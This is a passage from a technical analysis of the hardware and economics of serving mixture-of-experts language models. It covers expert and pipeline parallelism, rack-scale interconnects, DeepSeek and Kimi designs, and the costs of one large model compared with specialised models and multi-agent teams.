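Confusingly, DeepSeek also uses "expert" for separate specialised models. After training the base of V4, the company made versions for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them, which it released as V4.

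### Why an expert layer should stay inside one rack

Engineers usually place different experts on different chips, which they call expert parallelism. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a benchmark of the expert layer in Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, divides the layer's 896 experts among 8, 16 or 32 chips, which gives each chip 112, 56 or 28. But Pope pointed out to Patel that DeepSeek's 256 experts cannot be shared equally among a rack's 72 chips, so in Pope's example the operator uses 64 chips with four experts each and ignores the other eight chips. The designers of A.X K2 chose 256 experts partly because a power of two is easy to divide.

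Each chip also serves some of the users. It runs attention for their tokens and has its own copy of the router. After routing, the chip sends each token's list to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then collects the results. A single token needs at most eight other chips, but a chip handles many tokens at once and their experts could be on any chip. So in every layer, every chip sends data to every other chip twice, once to deliver lists and once to return results, which engineers call all-to-all traffic.

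Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how long it takes. Suppose each chip is processing 32 tokens, and each token goes to nine experts (eight chosen and one shared). A token's list has about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 = 6 megabytes per chip, per layer

This exchange takes 121 microseconds over a data-centre network at 50 GB/s, and 6.7 microseconds over the links in a Blackwell rack at 900 GB/s. DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches, one exchanging data while the other computes, so each layer takes twice as long as one exchange. With 61 layers, the exchanges alone take 14.8 milliseconds per token on the network and 0.82 milliseconds in the rack. That limits each user to 67 tokens a second on the network and about 1,200 in the rack. Zhao and colleagues stress that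 the figure for the rack is theoretical, because it leaves out most of the other work.

If an operator spreads the expert layers over two racks, half of each chip's traffic has to leave the rack, over a link that Pope puts at about an eighth of the speed of the links inside it. (Sul and colleagues give 900 GB/s inside a Blackwell rack and 100 GB/s outside, which is a ninth.) At an eighth of the speed, sending that half takes four times as long as the whole exchange would take within one rack. With R racks the factor is 8 × (R − 1) ÷ R, so an exchange across four racks takes six times as long.

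A second rack doubles the number of chips that can read parameters at once. For DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, one Blackwell rack reads all 671 GB in about 1.2 milliseconds, and two racks take 0.6. But exchanges between chips take about 3.3 milliseconds instead of 0.82, so the second rack adds about 2.5 milliseconds of exchange time to save 0.6 milliseconds of reading.

### Passing whole layers from rack to rack

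An operator with several racks can also split the model between layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first rack might run layers 1 to 15 and send the result to the second rack, which runs the next 15. This needs far less traffic between racks than splitting each layer across them.

Pope derived the condition under which the slow link does not hold things up. For each token, a rack that runs L layers sends the list out to k experts and back again in every layer, which makes 2 × k × L transfers on the fast links. It then sends the list to the next rack once, on the slow link. If the fast links are s times as fast, the slow link takes less time than the fast ones whenever

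2 × k × L ≥ s

With DeepSeek-V3's eight chosen experts and a ratio of eight, one layer per rack is enough to meet the condition, since 16 ≥ 8. DeepSeek's one-byte compression on the way out lowers the 16 to 12, which is still enough. Kimi K3 chooses 16 experts, but *GC-MoE K3* reports that the layer first halves the length of each token's list, so one layer of K3 also gives 16. With 15 layers per rack, the condition holds by a very wide margin.

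Pipelining saves less than it seems to, however. Only one rack is working on a given batch at any moment, so to keep four racks busy the operator needs four batches in progress, each with its own KV caches. Writing E for the chips that share a layer, P for the number of racks, b for the batch size and c for the size of one user's cache, each chip has to hold

parameters ÷ (E × P) + b × c ÷ E

and the number of racks has dropped out of the second term. For Kimi K2.6 on 64 chips per rack, with 4,500 users and 265 megabytes of cache each, one rack needs about 8 GB of parameters and 19 GB of caches on every chip. Four racks cut the 8 to 2 and leave the 19 alone. A current Blackwell chip has 279 GB, so the saving is hardly worth having.

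Each hop to another rack also delays the token. Pope guessed that a hop takes a few milliseconds and said the guess could be off by a factor of ten. If the guess is right, using four racks would lengthen a 20-millisecond step to about 30 milliseconds. Pope said that large training runs certainly use pipelining, but that operators seldom use it for serving, and then only across about two racks.

### How large a model one rack can serve

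Pope concluded from this that the cost of arithmetic limits how many active parameters a model can have, and the size of the scale-up domain limits how many it can have in total.

The limit on active parameters follows from the batch calculation, because the cost of a token in a full batch comes mainly from the arithmetic on its active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025), so a K3 token needs at least 3.25 times as much of this arithmetic.

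On a modern rack, the limit on total parameters usually comes from the time it takes to read them all for every token. People often attribute it to memory capacity, as Patel did at first, but capacity is rarely the problem. A Blackwell rack has about 20 TB, and K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB at half a byte each. Pipelined racks read their shares one after another, so they are no faster than one rack. Only chips that work on the same layer at the same time can shorten the read, and those have to be in one scale-up domain.

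The table shows how many parameters different groups of chips can read in 20 milliseconds, at half a byte per parameter. The last column crudely adjusts for real conditions by assuming that chips reach 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's fit to benchmark data, and that reading KV caches uses half of that.

| Scale-up domain | Total memory | Total bandwidth | Parameters read in 20 ms, rated | After the allowance |
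|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 1.1 trillion | 0.16 trillion |
| 72 Blackwell chips (one rack) | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 23 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| 72 Rubin chips (one rack) | 21 TB | 1,382 TB/s | 41 trillion (all that fits) | 8.3 trillion |

K3 is just under the figure for a Blackwell rack in the last column. That may be partly coincidence, since the 20 milliseconds and the half share for caches are round numbers, but Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more chips with fast links between them.

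Patel wondered whether this explains why models hardly grew for three years after GPT-4, which was rumoured to have over a trillion parameters. Pope thought larger domains had helped a lot, mainly by speeding up the read. Patel also suggested that Google's early lead in large domains explained its success, but Pope was more cautious because better training methods could also account for it.

DeepSeek's deployment of V3 suggests that the limit is soft. DeepSeek served the model on groups of 320 chips in 8-chip servers, so its expert layers constantly sent data over the slow network between servers. This was possible because V3's speed ceiling on such a network, 67 tokens a second, is still faster than people read. The size of the domain determines how fast and how cheaply an operator can serve a model of a given size, but operators who accept slower answers can split a model across several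 domains.

### From 8 chips to 72, and what comes next

In NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the scale-up domain was a server with 8 chips. Blackwell raised it to a rack of 72 chips. Pope described this as mostly a product decision to build whole racks instead of servers, with no great technical barrier. Further growth is harder because every chip needs cables to the switches in the middle of the rack. Doubling the chips therefore doubles the density of cables, in a rack already close to its limits on weight, power and cooling.

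Pope expected Rubin to have 500-odd chips per domain, but said that part of that number came from how NVIDIA counts and that the real increase was about fourfold. The Rubin system NVIDIA is now shipping has 72 chips per domain, the same as Blackwell. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that OpenAI would deploy Rubin at scale in the third quarter of 2026. NVIDIA's roadmap includes domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 chips, according to Sul and colleagues. An analyst who relies on a roadmap could easily overestimate the domain size available to operators today by a factor of eight.

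Rubin speeds up each chip and its links, but bandwidth still drops about as steeply at the edge of the rack as before. Each chip has 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth to the rest of its rack according to NVIDIA's launch announcement, carried by Signal Integrity Journal, or about 3 TB/s according to other NVIDIA figures. That is seven or eight times the 0.45 TB/s available for traffic leaving the rack.

Other companies build large domains too. Sul and colleagues list AMD's Helios racks, Amazon's Trn2 UltraServers and Google's TPU pods (TPUs are Google's AI chips). They say vendors now put tens to thousands of chips in one domain. Pope, who used to design TPUs, said Google had very large domains long before NVIDIA did.

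### What extra experts buy

Larger domains make it practical to add experts, but that does not show that the extra parameters improve the model. Pope's evidence on this was a 2022 paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters was as good as a dense model with 1.3 billion. The sparse model therefore needed about 3.5 times less arithmetic. If nearly all its parameters were in the experts, it had about 24 billion in total and took up 18 times as much memory as the dense model.

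Pope argued that this trade is worthwhile for an operator with enough users, because the whole batch shares each read of the extra parameters. It remains worthwhile until the operator runs out of users or memory.

Newer designs probably use their experts more effectively. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, credits DeepSeek with two changes. DeepSeek split large experts into many small ones, so that a token can combine more of them with the same amount of arithmetic. It also added a shared expert for knowledge that every token needs, so that the others need not all learn it. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses small experts without a shared one, so the shared expert is optional. The survey says the question for current designs is whether adding experts still improves a model when its active parameters stay the same.

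Developers have mostly behaved as if it does:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

The Korean models are the clearest example of adding experts, because their developers changed little else about the size. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 192 experts per layer and 519 billion parameters. Its successor, A.X K2, has 256 experts and 688 billion parameters, but still has 33 billion active parameters. The A.X K2 developers chose the number of experts based on the amount of computation available for training. This suggests that they expected a larger pool to justify the extra resources, but it doesn't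 measure the gain.

Moonshot reports that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure reflects the combined effect of new attention and training methods, better data and more experts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to sparsity. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 does, 16 of 896, but the model as a whole is not sparser, because its ratio of total to active parameters is slightly lower than K2's.

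Comparing DeepSeek's two V4 models gives a hint about what the extra parameters do. V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters with 13 billion active, comes fairly close to V4-Pro on reasoning when it can write more tokens before answering. It does worse on tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. Flash also has fewer active parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total size. Still, the results fit the view that a large pool of experts mainly stores facts, which a single model would need to serve users on many different subjects.

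The savings in training are clearer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. V3 has many more parameters but needs about a tenth as many operations per token.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot designed around slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links to comply with US export rules. Each chip could send 200 GB/s to the others in its 8-chip server and 50 GB/s to chips in other servers. The 256 experts of a layer were spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so most of the traffic between experts had to use the slower network between servers.

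DeepSeek designed the model around the layout of the network. A token's list has to cross the network only once for each server that holds any of its experts, since the chips inside the server can then pass it on over the faster links. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and would be in 5.3 on average if the router chose at random. DeepSeek split the experts into eight groups of 32, put one group on each server, and allowed each token to use experts from at most four groups. This halves the traffic in the worst case and cuts the random average by at least a quarter. However, a token whose eight best experts are in five servers has to replace at least one of them with a lower-ranked expert.

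The links also affected other design choices. DeepSeek's engineers avoided splitting individual tables between chips during training because that would have needed too much traffic inside each server. They developed a more accurate 8-bit format for data exchanged between chips, but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100% to the overhead of the exchange. During training, up to 20 of each chip's more than 100 processing blocks handled only communication.

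V4 has no limit on the number of servers per token. DeepSeek instead has the chips communicate while they compute. They process experts in small waves, and during each wave the data for the next one arrives and the results of the previous one leave. In the company's tests on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, this made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without it.

The communication can overlap completely with the arithmetic if there are enough operations per byte sent. Suppose a token's list has h numbers and an expert is d numbers wide inside. Each token sent to an expert then needs 6 × h × d operations, because the expert has three tables and each number in them needs a multiplication and an addition. It also needs 3 × h bytes of traffic, so there are 2 × d operations per byte, which is 6,144 for V4-Pro. If a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed is below that number,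 the arithmetic takes longer than the traffic and the links are no longer the limit.

A Blackwell chip does about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, assuming 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed of 4-bit. Links inside the rack carry 900 GB/s, which gives about 5,600 operations per byte, just under the threshold. Links out of the rack carry 100 GB/s, which gives 50,000, about eight times the threshold. So DeepSeek's formula, which accounts only for bandwidth, also puts the boundary at the edge of the rack. DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for the threshold and not to build much faster links, since the extra bandwidth brings little benefit. That advice holds for experts of this width. V3's experts appear to be a third narrower, and the links inside a Blackwell rack would be too slow for them.

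Moonshot had a different problem with K3, which was uneven work across chips. A layer finishes only when its slowest chip does, so if a popular expert draws twice its share of tokens, the other chips stand idle while one catches up. This is hard to avoid with 896 experts. According to Open Source For You, Moonshot wrote a library called MoonEP to deal with it. After the router assigns tokens to experts, MoonEP works out which experts will be busy and copies them to other chips in advance, so that every chip gets exactly the same amount of work. This uses extra memory and some bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, which suits a rack with memory to spare.

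### The price in serving

Ma and Patterson take a less favourable view of mixtures of experts. They grant that sparsity improves quality for a modest increase in training cost, but argue that it makes serving harder. A sparse model takes up more memory and so needs more chips, and its experts add traffic between those chips. They list memory capacity, memory bandwidth and communication delays between chips as limits on serving mixtures of experts, but not arithmetic.

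They also argue that engineers pay too much attention to bandwidth. Chips serving a model exchange small messages very often, and for small messages, latency (the fixed delay before any data arrives) matters more than bandwidth.

Measurements by Sul and colleagues show how much this depends on the amount of data. They timed the first half of an exchange, in which tokens travel to their experts, with the large batches used in training. Each chip handled 7,168 tokens and sent each one to four experts. Sending this data at the link's full speed would take about 450 microseconds. Their best method took 638 microseconds with 64 chips, so bandwidth accounts for most of the time. When chips pushed data to one another and then had to signal that it had arrived, the signalling added 39 microseconds with 4 chips and 135 with 64, although each chip sent the same amount of data.

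In Zhao and colleagues' serving example, each chip has only 32 tokens. The same half of the exchange moves about 1.8 megabytes per chip, in messages of roughly 29 kilobytes, and takes 2 microseconds at full speed. A delay of a few microseconds would be longer than the transfer. With 61 layers and two exchanges per layer, each microsecond of delay per exchange adds 0.12 milliseconds per token, so a 7-microsecond delay would double the theoretical time of 0.82 milliseconds per token.

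Software can remove some of the delay. Sul and colleagues had each chip fetch its incoming tokens instead of waiting for others to send them, which cut the signalling time to 4 microseconds or less. DeepSeek did the same in V4 for the same reason. Calculations that use only bandwidth are still best cases, including Pope's condition for pipelining and DeepSeek's threshold, and they are most optimistic for small batches and fast answers.

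Ma and Patterson's objection is strongest for an operator with a moderate number of users. In a batch of thousands, the extra reads add little per user, and a single user activates so few experts that the server needs plenty of memory but not much bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues say that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, can run the full DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. This is plausible, because the 37 billion active parameters take up 18.5 GB at half a byte each. Reading them 20 times a second needs 370 GB/s, about what seven or eight ordinary memory modules supply. With 32 users at once, the same server would have to read about two-thirds of the experts at every step and would become very slow.

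## Comparing one large model with several specialised ones on the same hardware

A fair comparison gives both options the same chips and the same users. People often compare a small model on eight chips with a large one on 64 and conclude that the small one is eight times cheaper, leaving out the seven other small models needed to cover the rest of the work.

### Sixty-four chips, used two ways

In this example, an operator has 64 chips that each read 8 TB/s from memory, as a Blackwell chip does. The chips can hold either one model of a trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K2.6, or eight specialised models of 125 billion parameters, each on eight chips. Every parameter takes half a byte. At any moment 4,000 users are waiting for their next token, and each has a KV cache of 265 megabytes, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi. For now, the users are spread evenly across the eight models' subjects.

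| | One model on 64 chips | Each of eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to read per step | 500 GB | 62.5 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 512 TB/s | 64 TB/s |
| Time to read the parameters | 0.98 ms | 0.98 ms |
| Users in the batch | 4,000 | 500 |
| Parameter bytes read per token | 125 MB | 125 MB |
| Time per step, with caches | 3 ms | 3 ms |

Each specialist has an eighth of the data to read and an eighth of the bandwidth to read it with, so reading takes as long as it does for the large model. The same is true for any number of specialists. Splitting M bytes of parameters k ways over n chips of bandwidth W gives a reading time of (M ÷ k) ÷ (W × n ÷ k), and k cancels. Real chips would be slower than these rated figures, but by a similar factor in both cases. So when traffic is spread evenly across the specialists, memory bandwidth doesn't favour either option.

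The last row assumes that a specialist's cache takes as many bytes per token as the large model's. A smaller model usually has fewer layers and so a smaller cache, which would give the specialists an advantage that grows with the length of the conversation.

If a specialist keeps Kimi's ratio of total to active parameters, it uses 4 billion parameters per token instead of 32 billion and needs an eighth of the multiplications. This speeds up prefill, where arithmetic limits speed, but it helps decode only when batches reach the break-even size. That size depends only on the ratio, so each specialist needs as many users as the large model does, about 9,800 on the parameter-only count, and all eight together need 78,000. With 4,000 users, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time whether the hardware runs one large model or eight specialists.

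A designer could also give each specialist 32 billion active parameters out of its 125 billion. Each token would then take as much arithmetic as it does in the large model, and the eight specialists would together reach capacity at the same 9,800 users.

### When demand is uneven

Now suppose that half of the 4,000 users want the coding specialist and the rest are spread evenly across the other seven. On its eight chips, the coding model reads 62.5 GB of parameters and 530 GB of caches per step, which takes 9.3 milliseconds. The other seven models have about 286 users each and finish a step in 2.2 milliseconds. The single large model would still take 3 milliseconds per step for everyone, because its step time doesn't depend on what users ask about.

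The operator can assign more chips to the models with more users. With 24 chips for the coding model and six for each of the others, every step takes about 3 milliseconds again, and the total is 66 chips instead of 64. Uneven demand therefore requires very little extra hardware if it is steady and the operator can divide the hardware freely.

Specialised models need more chips when the chips come in servers of eight. A coding model spread over three servers would send its expert traffic over the slow network between them, so the operator would probably run separate copies, each on one server. Every copy stores and reads the full 62.5 GB. A copy can serve 500 users at 3 milliseconds a step, so the coding model needs four copies, and the other seven models need a server each. The 11 servers contain 88 chips, over a third more than the large model needs.

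Demand also fluctuates by chance. If users come and go independently, a service that averages 4,000 users will vary by about 63 (the square root of 4,000), and one that averages 500 by about 22. An operator who wants room for three times this variation needs 5% extra capacity for the large model and 13% extra for each specialist. Real demand varies more, since a software release or a tax deadline sends many people to the same specialist at once.

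A small operator needs less spare hardware to cover failures if it runs the specialists. One extra server of eight Blackwell chips has 2.2 TB of memory, enough to hold all eight specialists, so it can take over for any failed server and adds only an eighth to the hardware. The large model uses 64 of a rack's 72 chips, which leaves eight to replace any that fail, but the operator needs a second rack in case the whole rack fails. This matters little to an operator who already runs 20 copies of the large model, because one more copy adds only 5% to the hardware.

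### Moving a conversation to another model

Suppose an agent has built up a 100,000-token conversation with the coding specialist and now needs advice on a software licence. The legal specialist can't use the coding specialist's KV cache, because each model computes its cache entries with its own parameters. The legal specialist therefore has to prefill all 100,000 tokens. The large model would have kept using its existing cache.

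The table uses prices to estimate roughly what it costs to stay with the large model or move to a specialist, for one, two or three calls. The unit is the price of one fresh input token on the large model. Cached tokens are assumed to cost a tenth of that and written tokens five times as much, in line with the prices in Pope's lecture. Each call is assumed to send 100,000 tokens and write 1,750, or 57 tokens read for each one written. Yang and Shi (2026) measured that ratio for single agents in simulated customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

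| Calls | Stay with the large model | Move to a specialist at a third of the price | Move to a specialist at an eighth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,750 | 36,250 | 13,600 |
| 2 | 37,500 | 42,500 | 15,900 |
| 3 | 56,250 | 48,750 | 18,300 |

Handing off to a very cheap specialist is worthwhile even for one question, but a moderately cheap one has to keep the conversation for three calls to make the hand-off worthwhile. If the conversation then returns to the large model after the provider has deleted that model's cache, re-reading the text adds 90,000 units, which eliminates the saving in every row.

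Agents make this problem worse because most of the text they send has been sent before. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of long coding sessions in which more than 95% of the input is already in the cache. At that rate, a call with 100,000 tokens has only about 5,000 new ones to prefill. Handing one call in ten to a model that hasn't cached the text would add an average of 9,500 tokens per call and nearly triple the prefill work. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the benchmark replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, agreed to share, so the 95% applies to one product and may be high for other kinds of work. But agents now account for much of the traffic. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans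 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many models.

An agent can avoid the re-reading by sending the specialist a short brief instead of the whole conversation. This takes little compute, and most teams of agents work this way, but the specialist doesn't see anything the brief leaves out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information a "coordination tax".

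### Fewer fast links and less knowledge

A specialist needs only eight chips joined by fast links, while the large model needs 64. Any eight-chip server will do, including an older H100 server, which would read the specialist's 62.5 GB in 2.3 milliseconds. Eight such servers could also hold the large model and read it equally fast, but seven-eighths of its expert traffic would then leave the server at every layer. DeepSeek ran V3 this way and accepted a ceiling of 67 tokens a second. Specialists exchange only text, and 100,000 tokens of text is less than a megabyte, so they can be in different buildings or belong to different companies. For an operator who can't get modern racks, these lower networking requirements are probably the best hardware argument for specialists.

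The large model's advantage is that each token can draw on more parameters. A token can go to any expert in the trillion-parameter model, but in a specialised model it can only go to experts within that model's 125 billion parameters. An operator also cannot make a legal specialist by extracting the large model's legal experts, because research on what experts learn found few that match a subject.

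The eight specialists also duplicate general knowledge, since each needs grammar, common sense and basic arithmetic to be useful at law or chemistry. Suppose, for illustration, that this knowledge takes up half of each specialist, or 62.5 billion parameters. The eight together then hold 8 × 62.5 + 62.5, or about 560 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, compared with a trillion in the large model. If the large model stores the general knowledge once and divides its remaining parameters evenly among the eight subjects, it has about 117 billion for law, nearly twice what the legal specialist has. Under these assumptions, the specialist would hold less knowledge even of its own subject. If general knowledge takes up only a fifth of each specialist, the gap is much smaller, at 122 billion against 100 billion.

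This comparison covers only storage. The developer of a specialised model can spend the whole training budget on one subject, and many jobs depend more on skill than on facts, so the only way to know which model does the work better is to test them.

### One agent against a team of agents

The best-controlled experiments test something slightly different. They compare one agent with a team of agents that all use the same model.

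Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 260 configurations covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. One was a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked separately and pooled their answers, debated with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or both debated and reported to an orchestrator. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's extra members. The table gives the single agent's average score and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored.

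| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average over everything was −0.3%, which is close to meaningless, because it combines large gains with large losses.

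The records of individual runs help explain the spread. Teams did well when the parts of a job could proceed separately. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, however, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary.

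Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This figure is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimates from a statistical model, and the numerator, the effect of team size, is 0.040 with an uncertainty range from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could be zero or negative. The rule also fits the command-line tasks poorly, because a single agent succeeded on only 34% of them and teams still did almost no better.

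Yang and Shi tested the rule of thumb on customer service, using six fairly small models in about 7,950 simulated conversations with an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent usually needed, and the tokens it read didn't count towards that limit. It still scored 28 points lower on average (uncertainty range 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

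Yang and Shi report that the team had a serious handicap. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's write orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the customer. In one tied case, changing that model produced a 10-point gain for the team. The result is good evidence against that team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

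Other results they summarise mostly favour the single agent when both sides get equal computation. One exception relevant to specialised models comes from Kang and colleagues, who added a separate checker to verify an agent's actions against the conversation. This raised the rate at which the agent succeeded in all four attempts at an airline task by 6 to 12 points. A narrow role like this seems to help more than a general division of labour.

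An experiment on this section's question would need to compare models with different parameters, each trained for its role, with one large model on equal hardware. In both of these experiments, every agent in a team had the same parameters, so the results don't show whether specialised models are better or worse, although they are commonly misread as evidence against them, and the 80.8% gain as evidence for them. The experiments also used models well behind today's best and fairly short tasks. Yang and Shi note that industry reports describe large gains from orchestrating several agents, which together use many times the tokens of one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such gains would be expected on long jobs with many separable parts.

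### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) makes the best-known argument for specialised models. Most agents send every request to one large general-purpose model in the cloud, even though many requests are simple, such as pulling a date out of an email, choosing one of six tools or filling in a form. The paper argues that small models should handle these requests and outlines a procedure for moving an existing agent over to them. It is a position paper and does not report an experiment that settles the question.

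*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It recommends small models by default, with large ones as a fallback for multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgements, and combining information from very long texts. The survey also says that agents often spend their time waiting for tools and other software, in which case a faster or better model helps little.

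Memory bandwidth strongly supports this argument when the models are very small. One model in Yang and Shi's experiment, with 4 billion parameters, ran on a laptop. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 2 GB, which two ordinary memory modules at 51 GB/s each would read in 20 milliseconds, or 50 times a second. A model that small doesn't need to batch requests from several users, so it is affordable for one person, and it keeps that person's data on the machine.

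However, the survey's exceptions may cover most of the traffic. Quilici and colleagues say that long sessions with many turns, such as those coding agents produce, now dominate traffic on production servers. Small models could handle most of an agent's calls but process less than half of its tokens.

Low traffic weakens the case for giving each specialised model its own chip. If a company trains eight small specialists and rents one H100 for each at $2 an hour, it pays $384 a day whether or not anyone uses them. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, according to Epoch AI, so the same money buys 96 million output tokens a day from a much larger model, or fewer after paying for prompts. Renting eight chips is worthwhile only if the company has that much work for the specialists. Otherwise it does better to put all eight on one chip or use the large model.

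Teams of cheap agents can also lose their price advantage by using more tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrated team had 285% overhead compared with a single agent, and the most elaborate kind of team had 515%. The paper describes this overhead as tokens in some places and messages in others. If the figures are for tokens, the teams used 3.85 and 6.15 times as many as the single agent. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about five times as many tokens from Kimi K2.6 as from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, an orchestrated team on Kimi would cost about a quarter less than a single agent on Opus, and the elaborate team would cost about a quarter more.

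### Many copies of one model

The operator's third choice is to run eight identical copies of one 125-billion-parameter general model on the 64 chips. The bytes per token are the same as before, but any copy can serve any user, so uneven demand between subjects is no longer a problem. A conversation can also move between copies without being re-read, because a cache made by one copy works in all the others. At Kimi's 31 kilobytes per token, a cache of 100,000 tokens is 3.1 GB, which a Blackwell chip's 0.1 TB/s link out of the rack can send in 31 milliseconds. The operator gives up the large model's knowledge and the specialists' training.

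Worldwide, AI companies increase the supply of work from their models by running more copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the world's chips could run, counting each continuously running model session as one agent. Because makers of AI chips can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, Li and Bye calculate how many chips could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents one chip can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Each agent works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so together they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

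These are estimates of supply, and demand may not keep up. Li and Bye calculate that if companies sold a fifth of the computation at today's prices, they would take in $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' current growth would bring their revenue to roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Construction delays could also keep chips out of use. Still, Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

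The estimate counts sessions, not separate AI systems. If one copy of a model serves 2,000 sessions, as in Pope's example, 33 to 171 million agents need about 16,500 to 85,500 copies. Agents with very long conversations would need more copies, because fewer of them fit on each one. All those copies could belong to a handful of models.

With enough users for 16,500 full copies of one model, the chips could serve 16,500 different models just as cheaply, leaving aside spare capacity. Firms offer far fewer large models than that, so batching can't be what limits the number at this scale. The cost of training each model is a much more likely reason.

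(V4-Pro doesn't show what small models could do, either. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its agents are cheap for some reason other than its total size. Li and Bye don't publish the sizes of the frontier models, which their developers keep secret.)

### What firms sell

Most large developers sell the same kind of model in several sizes. The models that Kim and colleagues tested include GPT-5 with its smaller versions, mini and nano, and Google's Gemini in Pro and Flash versions. DeepSeek sells V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The smaller versions cover the same broad range of subjects as the larger ones, but less well and at a lower price. None of them is specialised like the models in the eight-way comparison, so the popularity of small models is weak evidence of whether customers want a separate model for law or chemistry.

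A model's price is a poor guide to its size. In May, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.4 mini cost about the same as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as profit, while Moonshot, which makes Kimi, sells close to cost. If so, Kimi is much smaller than GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini, despite their similar prices.

If demand outgrows the supply of chips, Epoch AI expects providers to reserve their largest models for work such as coding, where customers will pay for the best, and to move everyday use to smaller models. Providers would then assign models by the value of the work and would not need a different model for each field.

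A firm that sells a small and a large model can use a router, a program that decides which model gets each request. (A mixture of experts also has a "router", but it works inside a single model.) In a common arrangement, each request goes to the small model first and to the large one only if the small one fails. If the small model costs an eighth as much per request and fails 30% of the time, the average request costs 0.125 + 0.3, or 42.5% of what the large model alone would cost. This can save money even at quite high failure rates, but the calculation assumes that every failure is detected. An undetected error doesn't add to this figure, though it may be very expensive for the customer.

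Routing also leaves fewer users on the large model. If only 1,200 of the 4,000 users reach the trillion-parameter model on its 64 chips, each token's share of reading the parameters rises from 125 to 417 megabytes. A provider with enough traffic for dozens of copies can shut some down and keep the others full, but a small firm with one copy can't, so the router saves it less than the 42.5% suggests.

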